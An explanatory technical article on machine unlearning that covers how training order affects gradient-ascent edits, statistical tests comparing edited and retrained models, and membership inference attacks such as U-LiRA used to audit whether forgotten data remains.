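|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.61 | 2.14 | 1.46 |
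| 7 | 2.15 | 0.21 | 1.95 |
| 20 | −12.18 | −18.91 | 6.73 |

Suppose any prediction between 1 and 3 counts as a match (τ = 1). The model that saw B first is in this range after three, four or five steps of gradient ascent, and the model that saw B last is in it after six, seven or eight, so no fixed number of steps works for both. A developer who knew the order could pick a number that works here, but in a model with many weights, gradient ascent may never pass near the retrained model.

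The exponential growth is less serious than it sounds, because squared error has no maximum and gradient ascent eventually carries either model exponentially far from the target, even with only one training order. The formula also amplifies weight differences caused by the seed. Training order adds a systematic difference between models, which a path-oblivious edit ignores.

The conflict also arises under (ε, δ)-indistinguishability. The example has no randomness, so seven steps always give 2.15 with one order and 0.21 with the other. For both to match, retraining would have to produce each value with probability at least 1 − δ, which is possible only if δ is at least one half. Yu's master's thesis (April 2026), which shares the paper's title, proves that the divergence in the regression model violates the (ε, δ) definition.

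### Four orders of the same four datasets

Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned five language models, from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, on four datasets:

- 4,000 instructions with responses;
- 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, from a benchmark called TOFU;
- 8,000 worked solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems;
- 4,500 refusals to answer unsafe questions.

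The forget set was the refusals, which came first, second, third or last in training, while the other three datasets kept the same relative order. The edit was one epoch of gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO. The last two are variants of gradient ascent that change the loss so that the model is less likely to collapse.

The forget score is the fall in the average log probability of a standard refusal and 20 rephrasings of it. For gradient ascent, the scores were:

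| Model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |

The rows can't be compared because the edit used a lower learning rate for the two largest models. Within each row, forgetting was slowest when the refusals came last, which Yu and colleagues call the *recency effect*. In the largest Qwen model, the edit even made refusals more likely. If order made no difference, the probability that the same position would be slowest in all five models would be about 0.004. Across all three methods, the last position was slowest in 13 of 15 cases. Both exceptions are Qwen models edited with SimNPO, although the paper's text mentions only one.

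Damage to other abilities also depended on the order. With gradient ascent, the change in GSM8K accuracy across the four orders ranged from 12.1 to 36.2 percentage points for Llama 2 13B, a spread of 24 points, and from −22.5 to 5.9 points for Qwen2.5 14B, a spread of 28 points. The paper marks higher values as better, which would make some of these changes surprisingly large gains for an edit that removes refusals, but the spreads would be the same if the signs were reversed.

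The one-weight example suggests a partial explanation for the recency effect. The model that saw B last is closer to B's label, so its gradient is smaller and its first step moves the weight by 0.3 instead of 0.4. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, found that models become less vulnerable to privacy attacks on examples they have not seen recently. But how well the model fits the forget set cannot be the whole explanation, because Yu and colleagues found pairs of Llama models that began with almost identical predictions and still diverged during the edit.

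Another possible cause of the recency effect is the learning rate, which falls at the end of each stage and may let the model settle on the data it was trained on last. The effect appeared with two schedules, but both lower the rate at the end, so the experiment does not rule this out.

Training order can also change what an edit removes. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 40 unsafe questions, each with one refusal and two differently worded harmful answers. They trained on the three kinds of response in all six orders, then used gradient ascent against one of the harmful wordings. In four orders, only that wording became less likely. The other harmful wording also became less likely in the two orders where the model had learned the target wording first.

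Yu and colleagues call the narrower result superficial forgetting and describe it as often undesirable. That is right for safety. But the second wording was in the retain set, so a retrained model would have learned it, and an edit that also suppresses it removes too much to match that model.

The order of examples during the edit also affects the result. *On the Path Dependence of Gradient Ascent-Based Unlearning* (2026) found that reordering the same forget set, for instance by loss, changed the balance between forgetting and retention in image classifiers.

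### No retrained model in the experiments

The language-model experiments compare the edited models from the four training orders with one another, but never with a retrained model. Since the three retained datasets always came in the same order, all four original models have the same retrained counterpart. Large differences between the edited models are therefore evidence that some of them do not match it. But the experiments do not show which ones differ from it or by how much, and they do not measure how much retrained models vary.

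Retraining the smallest models to fill this gap would have taken little compute. Fine-tuning a model of about a billion parameters on all four datasets took roughly two hours on four GPUs, and a retrained model needs only three of them. Most of the reported results come from a single run for each order, so seed variation may account for part of any one difference.

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) did compare 100 edited models with 100 retrained ones for many settings of gradient ascent, but it used image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and did not vary the order of training. Most settings either barely changed the original model or broke it. This supports the view that gradient ascent rarely matches retraining, but it also suggests that the method has problems unrelated to training stages.

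### Edits that use more information

The 2025 paper makes no claim about methods that use the retain set, methods that change the original training to prepare for deletions, or certified methods that need more access to the model or data. The one-weight example shows why the first exclusion matters. Suppose the developer minimises the retraining loss on A, including its penalty, minus a multiple c of the loss on B:

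(w − 4)² + w² − c(w − 8)².

For any c below 2 this has a single minimum, so both original models end there regardless of training order. But the minimum is at 1.68 when c = 0.1 and at 0 when c = 0.5, while the retrained model is at 2. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) derives this gap for linear regression in general.

One step of Newton's method on the retain-set loss also removes the gap here. The step subtracts the slope divided by the curvature, which is (4w − 8)/4. Starting from 5 gives 5 − 3 = 2, and starting from 4 gives 4 − 2 = 2. The result is exact only because there is a single retained stage. With two or more, staged training does not generally end at the minimum of the combined loss, so a Newton step towards that minimum would not reach the model that staged retraining produces.

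Adding retained data does not always remove the dependence on order either. A language model's weights can move in many directions with little effect on the loss on the retained data, and the ascent term can still make two models diverge along those directions. Yu's thesis extends the exponential lower bound to a family of methods that add a retain-set term. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found cases in logistic regression where combining ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set produces a model further from the retrained model than the original was.

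A developer who knows the training history can use it to unlearn data. In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) take a checkpoint saved before the model saw the forget set, fine-tune it on that set, and subtract a multiple α of the resulting weight change from the final model's weights. The computation required depends only on the size of the forget set. On TOFU, the edited models behaved more like a retrained model than models edited with existing methods did.

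Order still affects the right choice of α. In the example, if B came last, the checkpoint is at 2 and training on B moves it by 3. Subtracting 3 from the final weight of 5 gives 2, which is correct, so α = 1 works. If B came first, the checkpoint is at 0 and training on B moves it by 4, but the later training on A halved B's effect. Subtracting 4 from the final weight of 4 gives 0, and only α = ½ gives the correct value of 2.

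### Which retrained model should count?

One repair is to include the training order in the counterfactual, so that the retrained model is what the same stages in the same order would have produced without the forget set. The formal definition that Triantafillou and colleagues quote arguably requires this already, because it applies to "a fixed randomized learning algorithm", and training on A then B is a different algorithm from training on B then A. Two edited models whose retained stages came in different orders can then differ and both be correct, if each matches its own counterfactual. The impossibility proof does not rule this out, because it assumes one shared retrained model.

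Fixing the training order makes the target well defined, but a local edit may still lack the information to reach it. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves this for methods that receive only the trained model and the forget set. For example, suppose the model is the median of the data. The datasets {−10, 0, 0} and {0, 0, 10} both have median 0, but retraining without the two zeros gives −10 for the first and 10 for the second. The edit receives the same median and forget set in both cases, so it must treat them alike and cannot be close to both answers.

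Such an edit can succeed only if the model stores enough information about its training data to distinguish the cases. For a simple classifier that normally stores just one boundary point, Radić and colleagues show that the storage needed grows in proportion to the number of deletions allowed. If the boundary point carries 10 bits of information about the data, handling any 100 deletions exactly can require 1,000 bits. Large neural networks already memorise much of their training data, but it is not known whether an edit could use that information to match retraining.

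A tester who does not know the order could instead compare the edited models separately with the distribution of retrained models for each plausible order, and accept a match with any of them. This suits outsiders who have only a model's published weights, but it can take many training runs. Three retained stages can come in six orders, so retraining ten models for each order would take 60 runs. This approach also weakens the claim, since an edited model could pass by matching an order that the developer never used. The edits in Yu and colleagues' main experiments would still fail, because the retained stages there had only one order.

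Yu and colleagues lean towards measuring the practical effects of an edit instead of comparing the edited model with a single retrained baseline. Removing a whole behaviour instead of examples does not avoid the problem, because the definition that Triantafillou and colleagues sketch for that task still refers to a model retrained by a fixed algorithm. A guarantee about outputs alone does not depend on training order, but it does not establish that the edited model matches a retrained one.

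## Comparing whole distributions of models

When the training recipe is fixed, a tester can apply the definition of a match directly. The tester trains many original models and edits each one, trains many other models on the retain set alone, and checks whether the two collections could have come from the same distribution.

Networks have too many weights to compare this way, so the tester reduces each model to a short vector of outputs, such as the probability it assigns to the correct label of each image in the forget set. The tester then compares how these vectors are distributed in the two collections of models. Because outputs are computed from weights, a difference between the distributions also refutes the claim about weights, but similar distributions support only a match on the chosen outputs.

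A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. Unlike a comparison of average accuracy, which uses only the mean of each set, it also covers their spread and how different outputs vary together.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The standard distance between two clouds is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a *kernel*, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two points are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²), is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed set by the bandwidth γ. The tester estimates the squared MMD as

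MMD² = (average k over pairs of edited models) + (average k over pairs of retrained models) − 2 · (average k over pairs with one of each).

If both clouds come from the same distribution, the three averages differ only by chance and the total is close to zero. The total is positive if the distributions differ, because models then tend to be closer to others in their own cloud than to those in the other cloud.

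Suppose the forget set has two images, and the tester has four retrained and four edited models. Two of the retrained models get only the first image right, and two get only the second right. Two of the edited models get both right, and two get neither right. Half the models in each group get each image right, so the two groups have the same accuracy on each image.

Let k be 1 if two models have the same pattern of right and wrong answers, and 0 otherwise. Two of the six pairs of retrained models match, so k averages 1/3 over those pairs, and the same is true for the edited models. No edited model matches a retrained one, so MMD² is 1/3 + 1/3 − 0, or about 0.67.

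### The permutation test

To find out whether 0.67 is large, the tester shuffles the labels. If edited and retrained models come from the same distribution, all 70 ways of dividing the eight models into two groups of four are equally likely. Each of four patterns appears in exactly two of the eight models, and MMD² depends only on how many of these matching pairs end up in the same group.

| Matching pairs kept together | Number of divisions | MMD² |
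|---|---|---|
| All four | 6 | 0.67 |
| Two | 48 | 0.08 |
| None | 16 | −0.50 |

This estimate of the squared MMD can be negative, although the true value cannot. Six of the 70 divisions give a value as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 6/70, or 0.086. The test does not reject at 0.05, even though the two groups have no pattern in common. With six models of each kind and three for each pattern, the p-value would be 6/924, or about 0.006.

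The result also depends on the kernel. If k is instead the share of images on which two models agree, MMD² is −0.33, the lowest value among the 70 divisions, and the p-value is 1. This kernel adds up agreement image by image, so it cannot detect a difference that is only in how answers to different images vary together across models.

With hundreds of models there are too many divisions to list, so the tester draws B random shuffles and computes

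p = (1 + number of shuffles with a value at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1).

If 12 of 999 shuffles reach the observed value, the p-value is 13/1,000. When the two distributions are identical, a test at the 0.05 level rejects at most 5% of the time, no matter how few models the tester has.

A badly chosen bandwidth can hide a real difference. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) computes the statistic at five bandwidths and combines the results with a smoothed maximum. It repeats the whole calculation for every shuffle, so trying several bandwidths does not raise the false positive rate.

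MMD is best at detecting broad, smooth differences. On a particle physics benchmark that involves finding a narrow bump on a smooth curve, MMD had low power to detect small bumps, and a variant called DrMMD did better. An edit that leaves one memorised example behind could produce a similarly narrow difference. No single statistic was best on all of Ribero and colleagues' benchmarks.

### Allowing a tolerance

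MMD tests whether two distributions are identical, which corresponds to ε = 0. To allow a tolerance, Ribero and colleagues use the *hockey-stick divergence*. For two distributions P and Q and a number γ, it is

HS_γ(P‖Q) = the largest value of P(T) − γ · Q(T) over all sets of outcomes T.

With γ = e^ε, the hockey-stick divergence is the smallest δ for which P(T) ≤ e^ε · Q(T) + δ holds for every T. The edited and retrained models are therefore (ε, δ)-indistinguishable exactly when the divergence is at most δ in both directions. The divergence is named after the shape of its defining function, max(t − γ, 0), whose graph is flat and then rises.

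Suppose models label a forgotten photograph as follows:

| Label | Retrained models | Edited models |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 50% | 52% |
| Dog | 30% | 23% |
| Fox | 20% | 25% |

At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is 1.105. Edited models output "fox" more than 1.105 times as often as retrained ones, with an excess of 25% − 1.105 × 20%, or 2.9 percentage points. Retrained models output "dog" more than 1.105 times as often as edited ones, with an excess of 30% − 1.105 × 23%, or 4.6 percentage points. The smallest valid δ is the larger excess, 0.046. The difference for "cat" is within the tolerance and adds nothing. At ε = 0.27, both excesses disappear.

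A tester who has only samples must also find the set T. Ribero and colleagues use a kernel method to estimate the ratio of the two model distributions' densities at each point, and take T to be the region where this ratio is at least γ.

They then calculate a p-value by shuffling. This simulates two identical distributions, but when ε is above zero, the null hypothesis also includes distributions that differ within the tolerance. Suppose 50% of retrained models and 55.3% of edited ones give a certain label, which is the limit at ε = 0.1. With 500 models of each kind, a simplified test that used only this label would reject about half the time, because shuffling gives both groups the same expected rate and sets the threshold too low. Ribero and colleagues' test re-estimates T for each shuffle, so its error rate may be different, but the rate is guaranteed to be at most 5% only when the distributions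 are identical.

### Forgetting ten images

Ribero and colleagues tried these tests on a small CIFAR-10 network with two convolutional layers. The forget set was ten random images. They trained the original and retrained models for ten epochs with 128 images per batch, and applied simplified versions of four edits:

- fine-tuning on the retain set;
- pruning the neurons that are most active on the forget set;
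- SSD, which shrinks selected weights;
- training on the forget set with random labels, then fine-tuning on the retain set.

They also retrained models from scratch without the ten images under two altered recipes, one with 256 images per batch and one with five epochs. These models contain no information from the forget set, so they should pass a test for leftover information.

The experiment used 5,000 models from each distribution (40,000 in all) and reduced each model to ten numbers. It ran every test ten times, each time on a separate group of 500 models from each distribution. The table shows the share of runs in which each test found a difference from ordinary retrained models. KALE is a smoothed estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are.

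| Models tested | MMD, ε = 0 | DrMMD, ε = 0 | KALE, ε = 0 | Hockey-stick, ε = 0 | Hockey-stick, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pruning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| SSD | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Random labels | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained, half the epochs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Retrained, larger batches | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

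At ε = 0, three of the four tests rejected everything, including both sets of properly retrained models. The fourth test, KALE, had low rejection rates, which reflect low power, since the other tests found clear differences in the same data. At ε = 0.1, three of the edits did better than either retrained variant. These rates are rough because there were only ten repetitions. A rate of 0.1 is compatible with a true rate from almost 0 to 0.45, and a rate of 0.4 with a true rate from 0.12 to 0.74.

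Ribero and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the usual definition of unlearning, although they agree that the tests detected real differences. Whether it is a flaw depends on what the developer claims. If the developer claims that the edited model is what the *same* recipe would have produced without the ten images, rejection is correct, because a network trained for half as long does not meet that claim. The rejection is a false alarm if the developer claims only that the ten images no longer influence the model.

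The Google Research blog post *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) gives Yu and colleagues' impossibility result as a second reason to abandon the two-sample test. But that result concerns models trained in several stages, and this network was trained in only one, so it does not explain the rejections in the table.

### Closer to which model?

Ribero and colleagues' solution is a *three-sample test*, which uses original, edited and retrained models. The null hypothesis is that the edited models are at least as close to the retrained models as to the original ones. Let D_r be the estimated MMD² between edited and retrained models, and D_o the estimate between edited and original models. The test statistic is

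z = (D_r − D_o) / √(Var(D_r) + Var(D_o) − 2 · Cov(D_r, D_o)).

A large positive z means the edited models are closer to the originals, and the p-value is the area under the normal curve above z. The covariance appears because both distances use the same edited models. Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues (2015) introduced the test in *A Test of Relative Similarity For Model Selection in Generative Models* and found that sharing one sample in this way gives more power than splitting it into two independent halves.

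In all ten repetitions, fine-tuning, pruning and SSD failed this test, while random labelling and both retrained variants passed. The test therefore removes the false alarms and detects edits that leave a model nearly unchanged. Such edits seem to be common. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) reports that edited models usually diverge much less from the original than a model that never saw the forget set does.

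However, an edited model can pass while still being far from the retrained model. If models were positions on a line, with the original at 0 and the retrained model at 10, an edited model at 5.1 would pass even though the edit had covered barely half the distance. A model at 1,000 would also pass, because it is 990 from the retrained model and 1,000 from the original. The null hypothesis is also that the edit succeeded, so a test with too few models to detect a failure will pass almost every edit.

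With a Gaussian kernel, a badly damaged model may even pass easily. If its outputs are far from those of both other kinds, the kernel between them is close to zero, and what remains is

D_r ≈ K_E + K_R and D_o ≈ K_E + K_O,

where K_E, K_R and K_O are the average similarities among edited, retrained and original models. The damaged model passes whenever K_R is smaller than K_O, which means that retrained models resemble one another less than original models do. This is likely on a forget set, because every original model has trained on those examples and most will fit them, while retrained models may disagree about them. If K_E is 1, K_R is 0.4 and K_O is 0.7, the distances are 1.4 and 1.7, and the damaged model counts as a success.

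This is probably not why random labelling passed. The hockey-stick test at ε = 0.1 never rejected it, and would almost certainly have detected a model whose outputs were far from those of retrained models.

The test can also be too strict. Pruning and SSD failed it every time, but at ε = 0.1 the hockey-stick test found a difference from retraining in only one of ten repetitions. Ten images are a tiny part of CIFAR-10, so the original models may already have been close to the retrained ones. An edited model can then be within the tolerance of the retrained models and still be closer to the original models than to the retrained ones.

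A different comparison would catch the damaged model. *RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) measures whether an edit has moved a model's internal representation of the forget set closer to that of a retrained model. On the line, the original is 10 from the retrained model and the damaged one is 990 away, so the edit has moved the model further away. Bounliphone and colleagues' method could test this too, with the retrained models as the shared sample. But an edited model at 1 would pass this comparison, so a tester would need both, and even then a model at 6 would pass.

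Ribero and colleagues do not use their results to rank unlearning methods, because they simplified the edits and did not tune them. They also leave open how to build a three-sample test from the hockey-stick divergence. Such a test would need new theory about how estimates of the divergence vary.

### The KL divergence of margins

An earlier measure needs fewer models because it compares distributions one example at a time. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, trained 100 retrained and 100 edited models and recorded each model's *margin* on each example, a number that measures how strongly the model prefers the correct label to the others. For each example they sorted the margins into 20 bins and calculated the KL divergence

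Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of retrained and edited models in bin i. They call the result KLoM, for KL divergence of margins. A score of 0 is a perfect match.

Suppose 60 retrained models fall in one bin and 40 in another. If the edited models split 50 and 50, the score is 0.02. If all 100 edited models are in the first bin, the second has q = 0 and the formula gives infinity. Georgiev and colleagues avoid this by replacing an empty bin's share with 0.00001, which gives a score of 3.9. A replacement value of 0.001 would have given 2.1, so large scores partly reflect this arbitrary choice. Using 0.00001 also caps the score at about 12.

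Georgiev and colleagues calculated scores on the forget set, the retain set and new images. They reported the 95th percentile for each because a good average can obscure a few badly matched examples. Many edits based on gradient ascent scored worse overall than the unedited model. Fine-tuning the original model to imitate the outputs of retrained models nearly matched them, with less than 5% of the computation of retraining. That method needs a retrained model's outputs, so their practical version predicts those outputs from thousands of models trained on random halves of the data.

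KLoM compares edited models directly with retrained ones, so a badly damaged model gets a poor score. But it cannot detect the difference in the toy example, where each image has the same distribution of answers in both groups. It also has no built-in p-value. In one analysis, Georgiev and colleagues treat scores below 6 as approaching reasonable unlearning, but acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary. Even two batches of retrained models would not score exactly zero against each other, so a tester should measure that baseline or shuffle the group labels to obtain a p-value.

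Later papers have used KLoM with very different numbers of models. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues kept to 100 of each kind. They warn that with a small forget set and enough settings to choose from, some run of gradient ascent will appear to succeed by KLoM, so the developer should fix the settings before calculating the score. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) used ten models of each kind and ten bins. If the replacement value is 0.00001, a single retrained model in a bin with no edited models adds 0.92 to the score when there are ten models of each kind, and 0.07 when there are 100.

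### Two language models

Training hundreds of large language models is infeasible, but a single model produces a distribution of responses because it picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to a set of probabilities. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares such distributions to check whether companies that sell access to a model are serving the version they advertise. The tester sends the same prompts to the company's service and to a trusted copy, then applies an MMD test to the two sets of responses. The test's kernel counts the positions at which two responses have the same token.

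With 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against altered models, such as those stored at lower numerical precision. It flagged 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each check cost less than a dollar.

Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on computer code and tested it on passages from Wikipedia. After 42 small training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time. They suggest this matters for unlearning because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to confine to one subject. An edit aimed at one book would probably change what the model writes about other subjects, and a test on unrelated prompts could detect that.

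This test accounts only for randomness in sampling text, but the claim of a match concerns randomness in training. With enough responses, the test would distinguish two models retrained with different seeds, so a rejection does not show that an edited model differs from retrained models in general. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sets its threshold by how much a reference model's own answers vary, which also does not cover variation between seeds.

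A tester can instead use MMD as a distance between models. Given K retrained models and the edited one, the tester computes each model's average distance from the others and checks whether the edited model's is the largest. As with any such ranking, reaching a p-value of 0.05 takes at least 19 retrained models, however much text each one produces.

### Any valid recipe

Ribero and colleagues suggest another null hypothesis that might suit unlearning better, that the edited models have the same distribution as models retrained under *some* recipe. This hypothesis is *composite*, meaning that it covers many distributions, and a practical test of it remains an open problem.

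It is difficult to decide which training recipes count. Ribero and colleagues allow any training procedure. Taken literally, this includes one that ignores its data and outputs exactly the models that the edit produces, which would make the null hypothesis always true. Georgiev and colleagues accept any reference distribution that does not depend on the forget set and produces useful models. This rule is better, but it is hard to check from the models alone. A tester could avoid the problem by listing the acceptable recipes in advance.

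Even with a fixed list, a test can lose its power. *API-TAIL* (2026) studies the similar problem of detecting companies that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. Honest companies also differ in their settings, so the paper lists 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and sets a threshold high enough to pass all of them. With this threshold, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test had zero power to detect a company that used a cheaper model for 10% of 200 short responses.

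The paper's own method first adjusts for shifts that affect all responses, such as those caused by a change of settings, and then counts individual responses that remain very unlikely under the advertised model. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases, but never detected it in one case. A test of unlearning could similarly compare a model's outputs on the forget set with its outputs on similar examples that it never trained on. A different batch size should shift both sets of outputs, while leftover memory of the forget set should mainly shift the outputs on that set.

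## Membership inference after an edit

Membership inference is the usual way to look for leftover memory of a forget set. An attacker guesses from a model's outputs whether a given example was in its training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on, so unusually high confidence suggests that the example was included. An attacker can test an edit in a similar way, by guessing from a model's outputs whether it was edited or retrained. If edited and retrained models had exactly the same distribution, no attacker could be right more than half the time in the long run. An attacker who reliably does better has therefore found a difference between them.

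### Removed against never seen

An ordinary membership attack separates examples that a model trained on from examples it never saw. After an edit, the forget set may fit neither group. Suppose training photographs have a loss near 0 and never-seen photographs a loss of about 1, and an edit raises the loss on a forgotten photograph to 12. An ordinary attack treats any high loss as a sign that the model never saw the photograph, and Hayes and colleagues describe an unlearning paper that counts every such result as a success. But an attacker who knows how edits behave would easily identify the forgotten photograph, because its loss is far higher than that of never-seen photographs.

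The attacker therefore has to learn the contrast between removed and never-seen examples, which can be set up in two ways. In a *comparison of examples*, the attacker is given one edited model and tries to tell the two kinds of example apart. In a *comparison of models*, the attacker is given one example and tries to tell an edited model's output on it from a retrained model's.

Only the comparison of models tests the claimed match directly. An edit that reset the network to random weights would pass the comparison of examples, because the model would perform equally badly on removed and never-seen examples. The comparison of examples is closer to a real privacy threat, though, because an outsider usually has access only to the released model.

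### One rule for all examples, or one for each

A *population attack* applies the same rule to every example. In the strongest version that Hayes and colleagues tried, the attacker fits a logistic regression on the edited model's outputs to separate half of the forget set from an equal number of examples never used in training. The attacker then measures the regression's accuracy on the other half of the forget set and an equal number of other unused examples. This requires no training beyond the regression.

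A single confidence cut-off works poorly when some examples are much harder than others. Suppose retrained models give the correct label of an easy photograph 90% confidence and edited models give it 97%. For a hard photograph, the figures are 20% and 60%. A cut-off at 80% labels the easy photograph as removed and the hard one as never seen, whether the model was edited or retrained. Separate cut-offs, at 94% for the easy photograph and 40% for the hard one, would classify both correctly.

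A *per-example attack* fits a separate rule to each example. The attacker needs many shadow models to learn how models behave on that example with and without it in training.

### LiRA and U-LiRA

The best-known per-example attack is LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2022. For an example x with label y, it has five steps:

1. Train many shadow models on data that include x, and many on data that do not.
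2. Record the probability p that each one gives to the correct label y, and rescale it to φ(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). This spreads out values close to 0 and 1, so that a bell curve fits them better.
3. Fit one Gaussian to the scores of the models that trained on x, with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and another to the scores of those that did not, with μ₀ and σ₀.
4. Compute the score s of the model under test, and the ratio N(s; μ₁, σ₁²) / N(s; μ₀, σ₀²), where N is the height of the bell curve at s.
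5. Guess that x was in the training data if the ratio is above 1.

The ratio comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. When the two distributions are known exactly, no test has more power than the likelihood ratio test at the same false positive rate. LiRA replaces the distributions of whole models with two bell curves fitted to a single output, so a better attack may exist.

Hayes and colleagues adapted LiRA into U-LiRA by changing the first group of shadow models. The attacker trains these models on data that include x, then runs the edit to remove x. The ratio now compares models trained on x and then edited with models never trained on x.

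Suppose the edited shadow models' scores for a photograph have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the retrained models' scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The means correspond to confidences of 88% and 62%. The model under test gives the correct label a confidence of 85%, which is a score of 1.73. The bell curves have heights of 0.69 and 0.19 at that point, so the ratio is 3.7, and the probability that the model was edited is 3.7/4.7, or about 0.79.

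For this photograph, the rule means guessing "edited" whenever the confidence is between 78% and 98%. If the bell curves are accurate, the rule is correct for 92% of edited models and 79% of retrained ones, or about 85% overall.

### Results on image classifiers

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 classifiers, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training set. They edited each classifier 40 times, each time with a different forget set of 200 images from a single class, which produced 10,240 edited models. Half served as shadow models and half as targets. For each image in the class, there were 128 shadow models in which it was removed, 128 in which it was retained and 128 that had never trained on it. They excluded runs that failed an edit's own success criteria, so the results describe only edits that appeared to work.

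Before any edit, the population attack and U-LiRA were both right more than 78% of the time. The SCRUB edit trains the model to depart from its original predictions on the forget set and keep them on the retain set. The ℓ1-sparse edit fine-tunes the model on the retain set while pushing its weights towards zero. Both edits seemed to do well against the population attack, whose accuracy fell below 55%. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times the population attack's, which would put its accuracy at no more than about 60 to 65%.

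U-LiRA's algorithm calls for retrained models, but this experiment took its scores for never-seen images from edited models that had forgotten other images. It therefore compared removed images with never-seen images, and any change that an edit made equally to the scores of both groups would not have affected the result.

Average accuracy also hid large differences between images. Every edit made some forgotten images easier to identify than before. Results for the same image also varied by chance. For one image, Hayes and colleagues made 100 edited models that differed only in the order of their data. U-LiRA's average probability that the image had been removed was above 0.9, but for ten of the models it wrongly concluded that the image had never been in training. A tester with only one of these models would have had a one in ten chance of getting that wrong answer.

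### Harm to retained examples

Edits also made membership inference easier on images that no one had asked to remove. After NegGrad+, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, U-LiRA identified nearly 70% of the retained images more confidently than before. The share was over half for SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse. Hayes and colleagues suggest that this happens because fine-tuning on the retain set makes the model overfit it.

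This harms privacy, but retraining may have the same effect. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) ran a population attack before and after full retraining without the forget set. On CIFAR-10, the share of retained images that the attack labelled as training data rose from 80.3% to 90.9%. These figures cover only correct identifications, so part of the rise could come from the attack labelling more images of every kind as training data. Even so, a tester needs retrained models to judge whether an edit harmed retained examples more than retraining would have.

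*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports a mismatch between edited and retrained models on retained CIFAR-10 images that models classify correctly mainly by memorising them. A retrained model classified 96.2% of these images correctly, while models from four different edits classified between 45.1% and 81.0% correctly. The edits had removed memorised information that retraining would have kept.

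### Results on a language model

Hayes and colleagues also tested Google's language model PaLM 2. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses plus 300 they wrote themselves: 100 random strings, 100 invented private facts, such as a named person's salary, and 100 false answers, such as that the moon is made of cheese. They trained 20 models with the extra 300 examples and 20 without. From each of the models trained with them, they removed one group of 100 at a time, using each of two simple gradient-based edits separately. This produced 120 edited models in addition to the 40 fine-tuned ones, so the paper's total of 2,400 appears to count pairings.

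This experiment compared edited models with models that had never trained on the examples. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at about 80% or higher for the private facts and false answers, however long the edit ran. Each bell curve was fitted to only ten shadow models. All the models started from the same pretrained one, so the experiment tested whether an edited model matches one fine-tuned again without the examples, not one pretrained from scratch without them.

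For the random strings, by contrast, two passes of one edit made their losses overlap with those of never-seen strings, and the attack became much less accurate. Running the edit longer pushed the losses past that point, which made the forgotten strings stand out again and raised the attack's accuracy to 100%.

To remedy this, Hayes and colleagues tried stopping the edit on each string once its probability fell to the average for models that had not trained on it. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time. Those strings' probabilities kept falling while the edit continued on the others, probably because the model was learning to give any random string a high loss.

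### What a score near 50% leaves open

Some edits withstand strong attacks. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) describes AMUN, an edit that fine-tunes the model on copies of the forgotten images, altered slightly so that the model misclassifies them. After AMUN removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10, strong membership attacks did no better than guessing. This is better evidence than a failed population attack, but it shows only that those particular attacks failed.

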